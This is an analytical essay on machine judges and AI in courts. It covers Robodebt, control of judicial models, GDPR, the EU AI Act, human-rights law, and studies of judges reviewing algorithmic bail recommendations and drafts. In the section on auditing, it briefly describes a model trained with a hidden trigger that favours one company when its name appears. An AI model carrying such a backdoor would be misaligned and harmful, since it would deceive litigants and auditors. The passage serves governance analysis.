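In 2017 the welfare agency took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, which tells her story, also links the scheme to suicides.

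#### Why nobody stopped it

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022. Officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was legal. Tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, which corrected those debts, but the department kept using the method against everyone else.

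Outside oversight also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017, but a senior official, Serena Wilson, misled the investigation. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Royal Commission's report also criticises the Ombudsman's office.

The government did not stop raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

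In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and a costly failure of public administration. It also proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government had still not set up this body when IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* appeared in 2024.

A sealed chapter of the report referred individuals to other bodies for investigation. By mid-2024 the Public Service Commissioner had found that seven current and former public servants breached their obligations, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, but in 2026 it found that Wilson and another senior official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the former prime minister Scott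 Morrison and three others. It referred nobody for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

Defenders of machine decisions can fairly say that people caused all this. Officials chose an unlawful formula, and some misled those who asked about it. Software that applied the actual rules, fortnight by fortnight, would not have produced these false debts.

But automation made it easy to be wrong hundreds of thousands of times, and harder to tell who was responsible. Withnell misled another department over a cabinet paper in 2015, Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and software sent out the notices. Quite possibly, no person ever decided that de Somerville owed A$11,500. An official who had to work out each debt from payslips would at least have had a chance to notice that the method didn't work.

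Robodebt ended because people could challenge the government in a court it didn't control. If the welfare department had also supplied the court's software, with income averaging built in, the court might well have confirmed the debts.

### Who controls the model?

Judicial independence means that nobody outside the court, above all the government, can tell a judge how to decide a case. A minister who wanted a thousand judges to favour the tax authority would have to pressure many of them, and somebody would probably expose it. If one model decided every tax case, changing one instruction would be enough, and each judgment might still look normal on its own.

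Several people would have power over a machine judge's decisions. The developers who train the model influence how it applies a vague standard such as reasonable care, and those who update it can change this between one hearing and the next. The company that hosts it could cut off the court's access. They could also do harm unintentionally. For example, a company might make its model more agreeable to please ordinary customers, without noticing that this changes how the model treats a burglar who shows remorse.

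Briggs worries about who owns the AI platforms. Human judges and lawyers perform a public service under professional rules, and judges swear to do justice "without fear or favour, affection or ill-will". The platforms belong to a handful of large, mainly American companies, which in his view owe the UK no loyalty and escape its regulation. He says they exist to make money, "and maybe one day to rule the world". Briggs doubts that rules of court procedure are the main way to deal with this, and thinks another kind of regulation may have to be created from scratch.

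A government could reply that it will own the model, have outsiders audit it, and freeze it so nobody can change it in secret. Courts could already do much of this with an open-weight model, which they can run on their own computers without the maker's help.

Brazil's resolution includes parts of this approach. Courts must register their AI systems in a national catalogue, and their case software must list the models in use and their versions. Courts that develop models must keep copies of the data behind each important version for at least a year after that version goes out of use. Contracts must require technology companies to obey Brazilian law and court decisions, and must let the court end the contract if they don't. But a court need not deposit the source code if the supplier's licence restricts sharing it, so for many commercial products the public record would identify the model without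 letting anyone examine it.

#### Own, audit and freeze

State ownership would remove the foreign company, but the state is a party to every prosecution and to most disputes over tax and welfare. The ministry that brings those cases shouldn't control the model that decides them. In Brazil, a national committee oversees the courts' AI. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society representatives can speak on the committee, but only members from the judiciary and its council can vote. This keeps ministers out, but it also means the courts supervise themselves.

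Audits can miss deliberate tampering. Somebody could train a model to favour one company only when its name appears in the file, and auditors who never tested that name would not detect the bias. They would be more likely to catch it if they could also inspect the training data and the log of changes.

Freezing a model prevents secret updates but also preserves its mistakes. If parliament capped the interest on late invoices, the court could give the model the new statute without retraining it. A fault in how the model interprets statutes would be harder to fix that way. Somebody would need the power to unfreeze the model, and they could misuse that power just as a company could misuse its updates.

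Countries make human judges hard to remove so that a government can't sack one for an unwelcome ruling, but they keep some way to remove a judge who is corrupt or incapable. A machine has no protection from removal unless the law creates it. Without that protection, a ministry that kept losing cases could buy a different model and present the change as an upgrade.

Under a similar rule for machines, only a body independent of the ministry could approve a new version. That body could first run the old and new versions on the same few thousand past cases and publish every case in which the result changed. If the new version ruled for the government noticeably more often, people could demand an explanation before it decided a real case.

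## Does the law already require a human judge?

Most countries give judicial power to people, under conditions that only people can meet. Germany's Judiciary Act, for example, requires judges to be German citizens with a legal qualification and the necessary "social competence". A ministry that wanted to appoint a machine as a judge would therefore first need a law allowing it.

A parliament can amend an ordinary statute, however, so the harder question is whether a constitution, EU law or a human rights treaty would stop it from allowing machine judges. Few of these texts mention them. The clearest statements that a judge must be human often appear in documents with little or no legal force.

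### France's ban on judging people by their profile

French law comes closest to an explicit ban. When a court decision involves assessing a person's behaviour, Article 47 of Law 78-17, the data protection act, forbids basing it on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A similar rule has been in the act since 1978. *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022) reproduces a ministerial reply from December 2019 that calls Article 47 the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice.

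The ban is strict where it applies. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which a National Assembly committee adopted, contrasts the rule that a personality assessment may not be *a* basis for a court decision of this kind with the rule that automated processing may not be the *only* basis for other significant decisions. A French judge who relied partly on a COMPAS score when sentencing would therefore probably break the rule, even after studying the whole file.

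But the ban covers much less than "wholly algorithmic justice". In the café case, the court must assess the decorator's behaviour to decide whether he worked carefully. A program that analyses photographs and emails to find out why the paint peeled doesn't evaluate his personality, so the ban wouldn't apply. The rule about a decision's sole basis might apply, but it has exceptions.

The Senate's law committee wanted a wider ban. *Amendement n° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) would have barred any court decision based on profiling, which in EU law means automatically evaluating personal matters such as someone's finances, reliability or behaviour. Parliament kept the narrower wording. Even the wider version would not have prevented the use of a machine to decide what a contract means.

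The ministerial reply also mentions research applying AI to European judges' rulings, in which the error rate never fell below 20%. The ministry considered that too high even for a tool that only supports decisions. A more accurate program would meet that objection, but Article 47 would still apply because its ban doesn't depend on accuracy.

France also restricts research on its human judges. In 2019 it became the first country to outlaw using analytics to predict how individual judges will rule, according to Satterthwaite's 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*. As a result, a French newspaper could probably publish a detailed comparison of two machine judges but not of two named human ones.

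### The GDPR lets parliaments make exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a broader rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order to pay €1,800 has legal effects.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national legislation authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

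The exception for legislation matters most for courts, because a parliament could use it to authorise machine judgments without breaching Article 22, provided the safeguards were good enough. A separate EU directive on the use of personal data in criminal justice also lets national law authorise fully automated decisions, but the law must at least give the person affected a right to human intervention.

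Article 22 also protects only human beings. If a limited company owns the café, it can't use the GDPR to object to a machine's order, but a sole trader who owned the same café could.

#### When a recommendation counts as the decision

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the machine produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

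The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have escaped Article 22 because it made no decision, and the bank might not have been able to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The ruling also addressed whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or only lets people object to them, one of four controversies about the article that De Cooman identifies. The court treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never complains.

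If the same reasoning applied to courts, a judge's signature wouldn't always be enough to make a decision human. A judge who signs forty machine drafts in a morning is surely drawing strongly on them. But *SCHUFA* was about loans, and the court didn't say how much reliance is too much. In the German proceedings, a low score had led to loan refusal in almost every case. A litigant could use similar figures to show how rarely judges depart from a program's drafts, though that might be because the drafts are good.

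#### Britain's looser version

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone. The older, stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

The Act replaces the general restriction with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers may make regulations about what is meaningful, so the government, which is a party to many court cases, has some power to define when a human has taken part in a decision.

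Data protection law restricts automated decisions, but it doesn't give anyone judicial power, so it doesn't let a machine sit as a judge in the County Court. Parliament had to legislate separately for England's automatic convictions, and it would have to do so again to let a machine decide small claims.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case (Annex III, point 8(a)). It also covers similar uses in private dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's introductory explanation, adds that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

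That wording isn't a binding ban on machine judges, because it appears in a recital. The EU's courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but have held that recitals have no binding legal force of their own. The articles contain no such ban. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't prohibit it.

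Article 14 makes human oversight of high-risk systems a binding requirement. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Nothing in the article explicitly requires a person to decide each court case, although lawmakers did require a human check of each result for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. For those systems, two people must generally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

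An opponent of machine judges could reply that the Act presupposes a human judge. Point 8(a) covers systems that *assist* a judicial authority, so read literally it excludes a machine that decides alone. The Act might then regulate a judge's drafting tool more strictly than a machine that replaces the judge. A court would probably reject this strange result, either by treating the machine judge as high-risk or by using the recital to conclude that the Act never allowed one, though neither reading is certain.

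#### Which court tools count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives worked examples of which programs the Commission would classify as high-risk. A program that drafts judgments is high-risk, even for small claims and for payment orders that nobody disputes. So is a program for repetitive cases that extracts facts from claims, finds similar past decisions and suggests passages for the judgment. Frankfurt's Frauke closely fits that description.

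A program that only sorts incoming claims by type can qualify for an exemption. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether the court should admit a case and that recommendation goes beyond purely technical checks, even when court staff review it.

Speech-to-text software, programs that assign cases to judges, and chatbots that explain deadlines and forms fall outside the category. Errors by some of these tools can still determine who wins, for instance when a chatbot gives a litigant the wrong deadline. The European Commission accepts that a mistake in a transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights, but it classifies each system by its intended purpose rather than by the damage a mistake could do. This keeps the rules manageable for courts, but it also means that the heaviest duties don't cover several of the tools that people without lawyers depend on most.

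A supplier can't avoid these duties by promising that a judge will check the output, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. It also can't avoid them by splitting a drafting program into several harmless-looking modules, because the European Commission would assess the modules together if their combined output materially influences a decision.

#### The duties don't apply yet

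The oversight rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 is generally exempt from the duties until somebody significantly changes its design. If it is intended for public authorities, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Assuming courts count as public authorities here, a court could buy a drafting program in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. The GDPR and national law would still apply in the meantime.

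### Does a "tribunal" have to consist of people?

Human rights treaties, which bind the states that have joined them, would be harder for a parliament to get around. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, uses almost the same words and adds that the tribunal must be competent.

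Neither article says that a judge must be human. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, argues for a right to a human judge but acknowledges that Article 6 doesn't state one and that European courts have not yet considered a case involving a machine judge. The Convention dates from 1950, when all judges were human and there was no need to specify it.

The case against an implied right to a human judge starts from the treaties' silence on the question. The treaties list qualities that a tribunal must have, and a machine might have them. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights defined a tribunal by its function, as a body that decides matters within its competence on the basis of rules of law, after proceedings conducted in a prescribed manner. A machine court could be set up to fit that definition.

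The drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights never considered machine judges, so its silence about them doesn't imply approval. The Strasbourg court calls the Convention a "living instrument" and interprets it in the light of present-day conditions, so it could read that silence as allowing machine judges or as excluding them.

A later ruling better supports the other side. *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) concerned a judge whom a minister had appointed irregularly. The court held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, meaning people with technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to see how a machine could have moral integrity in the court's sense. A defender of machine judges would answer that the court was trying to prevent political appointments and, like the drafters, wasn't thinking about machines.

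#### Górski's argument from fairness

Marcin Górski, a law professor at the University of Łódź, argues in *Why a Human Court?* that independence and impartiality are the wrong grounds for excluding machines. Some scholars think an algorithm can't be independent because its programmers and data determine its decisions. Górski replies that education, legal databases and prejudice "program" human judges too. He says independence means nobody interferes with the decision, and engineers could in principle protect a machine from interference. Farooqui cites Górski for nearly the opposite view, so the scholarly agreement Farooqui describes is weaker than it appears.

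Górski relies instead on fairness. The Strasbourg court requires a tribunal to conduct a "proper examination" of each side's arguments and evidence, and he doubted in 2023 that AI could do this. He thought it couldn't keep up with changing social attitudes, as a court must when deciding whether a harsh criticism exceeded the generally accepted limits of exaggeration. It would also struggle with complicated evidence, where the meaning of one document may depend on several others. He added that judges sometimes have to sense when a government has failed so badly that the courts should step in.

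The doubts about attitudes and evidence depend on what the technology can do, and Górski limits his conclusion to AI "in its current state of development". LLMs are trained on many arguments about what people consider acceptable, so the example of exaggerated criticism looks weaker now. The point about failing governments is stronger, but it mainly concerns constitutional courts and would rarely matter to a decorator. He also accepts that relatively simple cases, such as unpaid invoices, may be an exception. If he is correct, the right to a human judge will cover fewer cases as machines improve.

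#### Satterthwaite's right without conditions

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, goes further in her July 2025 report (A/80/169). She reads the treaties' promise of such a tribunal as including "access to a human judge", and doesn't limit that right to today's technology. The right extends to small claims, because a person may depend heavily on a small sum.

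The report gives little legal argument for this. Satterthwaite draws on consultations with judges, who agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some cited the human understanding that family cases require or the dignity of criminal defendants, and others said that AI can't reason. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert, so states can ignore the report without breaking the law.

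The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, treats the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as absolute. If a human judge is part of that right, no state could make an exception, even for a parking fine. The word "access" may still leave room for machine decisions, because somebody who can take a machine's decision to a human judge has access to one, although this isn't quite what the judges she consulted wanted.

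Zou and Lefley, whose work Farooqui summarises, instead derive the right from human dignity, so their reading depends largely on the moral arguments about being heard by another person. In 2021 the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents lawyers, asked legislators to guarantee a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings". The request suggests that the Council wasn't confident the law already guaranteed one.

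#### Minor cases, consent and detention

The law may allow machines to decide minor matters even if a "tribunal" must be human. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), which concerned a traffic offence, the Strasbourg court accepted that officials who aren't judges may punish minor offences, as long as the person punished can then take the case to a tribunal that meets Article 6. A machine could probably replace those officials. People can also give up some of their Article 6 rights, as they do when they freely choose private arbitration. If the decorator and the café owner both chose a machine, the Convention would probably allow it.

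Article 5 of the Convention sets a different requirement for detention. The police must promptly bring a person arrested on suspicion of a crime before "a judge or other officer". In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the court held that this officer must personally hear the detainee. This would be much harder for a machine court to satisfy than the general requirement of a "tribunal".

A state could therefore probably let machines issue fines and uncontested payment orders if people could challenge them afterwards before a human judge. A state that let a machine make the final decision on a contested criminal charge would probably lose at the European Court of Human Rights, though nobody can be certain until the court hears such a case.

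### Courts and judicial bodies elsewhere

Outside the EU, courts and judicial bodies have been more direct, but their statements differ greatly in legal force.

| Text | Position | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China: Supreme People's Court opinion, 2022 | AI may never replace a judge's decision | Chinese courts, as policy rather than statute |
| Colombia: Constitutional Court, T-323 of 2024 | Judges may use AI but must reason and decide themselves | The parties and the judicial council; a precedent for other judges |
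| Pakistan: Supreme Court, 2025 | AI may assist judges but not replace them | Lower courts, on the points of law it decides |
| India: Kerala High Court policy, 2025 | No use of AI to reach findings or judgments | District judges and court staff in one state |
| Australia: *Pintarich*, 2018 | An official's decision needs a mental process | Judges in later federal cases about officials' decisions |
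| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States must protect judicial independence and access to justice | States that ratify it |
| UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | Guidance for courts that use AI | Nobody |

The Chinese opinion is the most sweeping. Under it, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology develops. Its output may serve only as a reference, and the judge bears final responsibility. Users may also decline AI's help or stop using it at any time. That freedom is hard to reconcile with FaXin's reported alerts to supervisors. Because the opinion is court policy, the Supreme People's Court could replace it without the legislature's approval.

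Colombia's ruling concerned a judge in Cartagena who included ChatGPT's answers to legal questions in a January 2023 judgment. The appeal was about whether an autistic child's family had to pay fees for therapy. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified a decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also ordered Colombia's judicial council to write guidelines, which the council issued in December 2024.

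The order of events mattered. A judge who asks for a draft first and then agrees with it might not meet the same test, even if the two judgments were identical. But the test depends on the judge's own account of what happened, which a litigant would find hard to disprove. Brazil's resolution avoids this problem by making judges responsible for what they sign, regardless of when they used the AI.

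Pakistan's Supreme Court based its position on the legitimacy of justice, which it traced to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience", in a passage Satterthwaite quotes. This is partly a claim about what people believe, and the survey experiments give it only partial support, since even minimal human review mostly closed the gap in perceived fairness.

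Kerala's policy is narrower but easier to enforce. It forbids judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and a judge who breaks it can face discipline. It is also easy to change, since the High Court that wrote it can withdraw it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention and UNESCO's guidelines add little to the treaties. Satterthwaite describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI and counts 16 signatories by mid-2025. The convention requires states to adopt measures that seek to protect judicial independence from misuse of AI, but it doesn't require a human judge. Satterthwaite recommends UNESCO's guidelines to courts that are writing their own rules.

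#### Is it a decision if nobody made up their mind?

Australia's *Pintarich* case shows what can happen when the law does require a decision to involve a mental process. In 2014 the tax office sent Pintarich a computer-generated letter stating that he could settle his tax debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

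Two of the three judges in the Federal Court's appeal division sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. An official had entered information into a template, but nobody had considered whether to waive the interest. The letter therefore contained no decision, and Pintarich couldn't hold the tax office to it. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to change as technology changes how officials make decisions.

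The ruling concerns officials rather than courts, and legislation can override it. Several Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as that of the official responsible for it. But where no such statute applies, requiring a decision to involve a mental process can hurt the people this might seem to protect. One of the main Australian laws for challenging the government lets courts review "decisions", so a person who received an automated demand might have to prove that somebody had made a decision. If courts applied the same test to machine judgments, a café owner who defeated the decorator's claim before a machine could later find that the case had not legally been decided.

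## Does human review keep a decision human?

Most rules on AI in courts address the objection to machine judges by requiring a person to approve the result. The EU's AI Act and Brazil's resolution do this in some form. In October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales also said that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and that they remain fully accountable for it, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

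A rule requiring a judge to review the machine's output can fail if the judge approves whatever the machine writes, because the machine then decides in practice. It can also fail if the judge changes the machine's results for the worse. The evidence from real courts includes at least as much bad overruling as blind approval, although commentators worry mostly about blind approval.

### How a draft influences the person who checks it

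Automation bias starts as a fairly sensible habit. If a program got 97 of its last 100 drafts right, a judge who searches the next one for mistakes will probably find nothing. After a few months of finding nothing, most people search less carefully. *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a November 2026 speech in which Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned that this danger grows as AI becomes more reliable. He thought the human in the loop could gradually become a rubber stamp.

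Anchoring is a separate problem. People choosing a number tend to start from one they have already seen and adjust it too little. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved towards the number they had thrown. A machine's proposal would probably influence a judge more than dice would, since it is about the case. If the draft orders the café owner to pay €1,200 of the €1,800, the judge may wonder whether €1,200 is a little too high and never ask whether the owner owes anything.

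Whether reviewers see a machine's advice before or after making their own judgment seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked Spanish adults to judge the guilt of several defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, the system was right about two defendants and wrong about the last one. Some participants saw its assessment before they judged, and the others judged first. Across two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw the advice first. The participants were not judges, and all the statements about a defendant pointed the same way, which is rare in a contested trial.

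The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and confirm or change it. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it. If most prisoners are correctly rated low risk, officials could agree with nearly every rating for good reasons and still trust the high ratings too much.

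A machine can also influence a judge without proposing a result. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, warned in 2026 that judges could come to depend on tools that quietly steer them to a result while they are still thinking (The Justice Gap, *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*). Her examples included standardised summaries. A court that forbids AI to suggest who should win removes the most obvious influence, but the AI can still affect the result if it chooses which of the decorator's emails the judge reads.

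### Judges who overrule bail algorithms

The best field evidence comes from American bail hearings. Bail decisions are easier to study than most other judicial decisions because some mistakes become visible when a released defendant misses court or commits another crime.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges regularly overrode the algorithm, in 18% of all cases and in 54% of those where it recommended detention.

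A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct just by being strict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared the defendants the judge released with the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.

That comparison depends on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. The researchers estimated this using the court's nearly random assignment of cases among judges on the same shift. Some judges released almost everybody below a given risk score, so their defendants' behaviour roughly shows how all defendants below that score would have behaved if released. The researchers extrapolated from these judges' results to estimate what would have happened if everybody below the score had been released.

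The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money than the weaker judges, who gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

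Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify which judges were good, so limiting overrides to the good judges would be hard. The good judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is good evidence about hurried review but weaker evidence about what a judge could do with an hour and a chance to ask questions.

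#### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a different risk assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, the judge received a recommendation on whether to demand cash bail or release the defendant without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from this trial.

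The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% of the time when the judge could. The recommendations therefore influenced the judge somewhat, but they did not detectably improve accuracy. A decision counted as an error if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or didn't require it from someone who went on to misbehave.

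The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. An LLM also did worse, but it was tested in 2024 and is now well out of date.

This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. The studies covered different tools and courts, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations unadjusted, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if its designers set the cut-off for cash bail too low. If that explains the difference, judges may add more by deciding how much risk to accept than by second-guessing the ranking.

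#### Recommendations as cover

An algorithm's recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing what the judge believes about the case. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This result is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can presumably point to that advice if the person reoffends.

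*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. But trials may understate the long-run effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's reliance on a tool as growing with exposure to it, and the judge in the Dane County trial saw recommendations in only half the cases.

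### What about drafts written by an LLM?

Judges may defer more to a draft judgment than to a risk score. A judge can reject a score as easily as accept it, but a judge who rejects a 15-page draft has to write a new judgment. The draft's reasons also make its result look considered.

In a survey of 112 American federal judges reported by Minnesota Lawyer (2026), more than 60% had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work.

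The largest experiment took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course.

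Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality did not get worse. The training also led judges to use the assistant more for tasks such as improving and summarising text, and less for writing whole documents or answering open legal questions.

This is encouraging evidence for using AI as an assistant, but it doesn't show whether judges catch its mistakes. A wrong judgment leads to an appeal only if the loser notices the error and can afford to contest it. There seems to be no published experiment in which judges review LLM drafts that contain known errors. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Until somebody runs one, rules that depend on judges checking drafts rest on the untested assumption that judges will catch the mistakes.

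### When checking adds mistakes

Even a conscientious reviewer can increase the number of errors. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 300 (3%) wrong. A judge reviews every result and corrects 20% of the errors, or 60, but also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,700 correct results, or 97. The court now has 300 − 60 + 97 = 337 wrong results, 37 more than without the judge's review.

Huq used the same kind of arithmetic against a right to human review, but it can also show when review is worth having. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors if

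*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, the judge would have to catch more than 97 of the 300 errors, or about 32%. The required catch rate depends heavily on how good the system is. The table keeps *f* at 1%.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 claims | Correct results wrongly overturned | Catch rate needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| 3% | 300 | 97 | 32% |
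| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 50 | About 100 | Impossible |

A better machine therefore makes review harder to justify, while automation bias makes reviewers less alert. If the machine erred in 0.5% of cases, even a judge who caught every mistake would leave the court with more errors than before, unless the judge also overturned far fewer correct results.

The court could instead send the judge only the claims that the system flags as uncertain. Suppose the system flags 1,000 claims, which contain 200 of its 300 errors. The same judge, with the same skill, would catch 40 of those errors and wrongly overturn 8 of the 800 correct results, leaving 268 errors. Errors are much more common among the claims the judge now reviews. This works only if the system's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors, and no person would review the 100 errors in the unflagged claims.

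Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. If the judge mostly prevents wrongful evictions and the new errors mostly involve small sums, the 337 errors could do less harm than the original 300.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

A rule that requires human review may do harm if the review often fails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems.

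Suppose a ministry wants to use a system that nobody would trust to decide alone. It adds a reviewer, and critics accept the system because a person has the final say. The survey experiments suggest that the public might well be reassured too, since even minimal human review closed most of the gap in perceived fairness. When the errors come to light, the ministry and the company that built the system can blame the reviewer for missing them.

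Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification and evidence.

Some people do oversee algorithms well, as a tenth of the bail judges did. This is largely consistent with Green's view, since he asks for evidence that the oversight works in the setting where an agency will use it. A court could meet his test by showing that its judges were like that tenth.

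A better reply is that a reviewer may learn facts the machine didn't have. The official who discovered that a background check had confused Catherine Taylor with someone else used information that wasn't in the file. The arithmetic above leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the reviewer and the machine have the same information. But the benefit is a much stronger argument for letting people bring new facts to a human than for having judges approve thousands of files that nobody has questioned.

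Defenders of oversight can also point out that even a poor reviewer will stop an absurd order, such as one that makes the café owner pay €180,000 instead of €1,800. But a line of code that compares the order with the amount claimed would stop it too. Green's argument is most convincing where a rule requires a signature and nobody measures what the signature achieves.

### Nine decisions a day

Careful review takes time, and courts usually adopt AI because they are short of time. Brazil's judges are an extreme case. They average nine decisions per working day, according to a December 2025 study that Briggs cites.

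At that pace, one judge would need 1,111 working days to decide 10,000 claims. If the judge spent ten minutes checking a machine draft for each claim, the work would take 208 eight-hour days. Almost all of the saving comes from the judge spending less time on each file. A judge who read the evidence as thoroughly as before would save only the time it takes to write the judgment, which may help but won't clear a large backlog.

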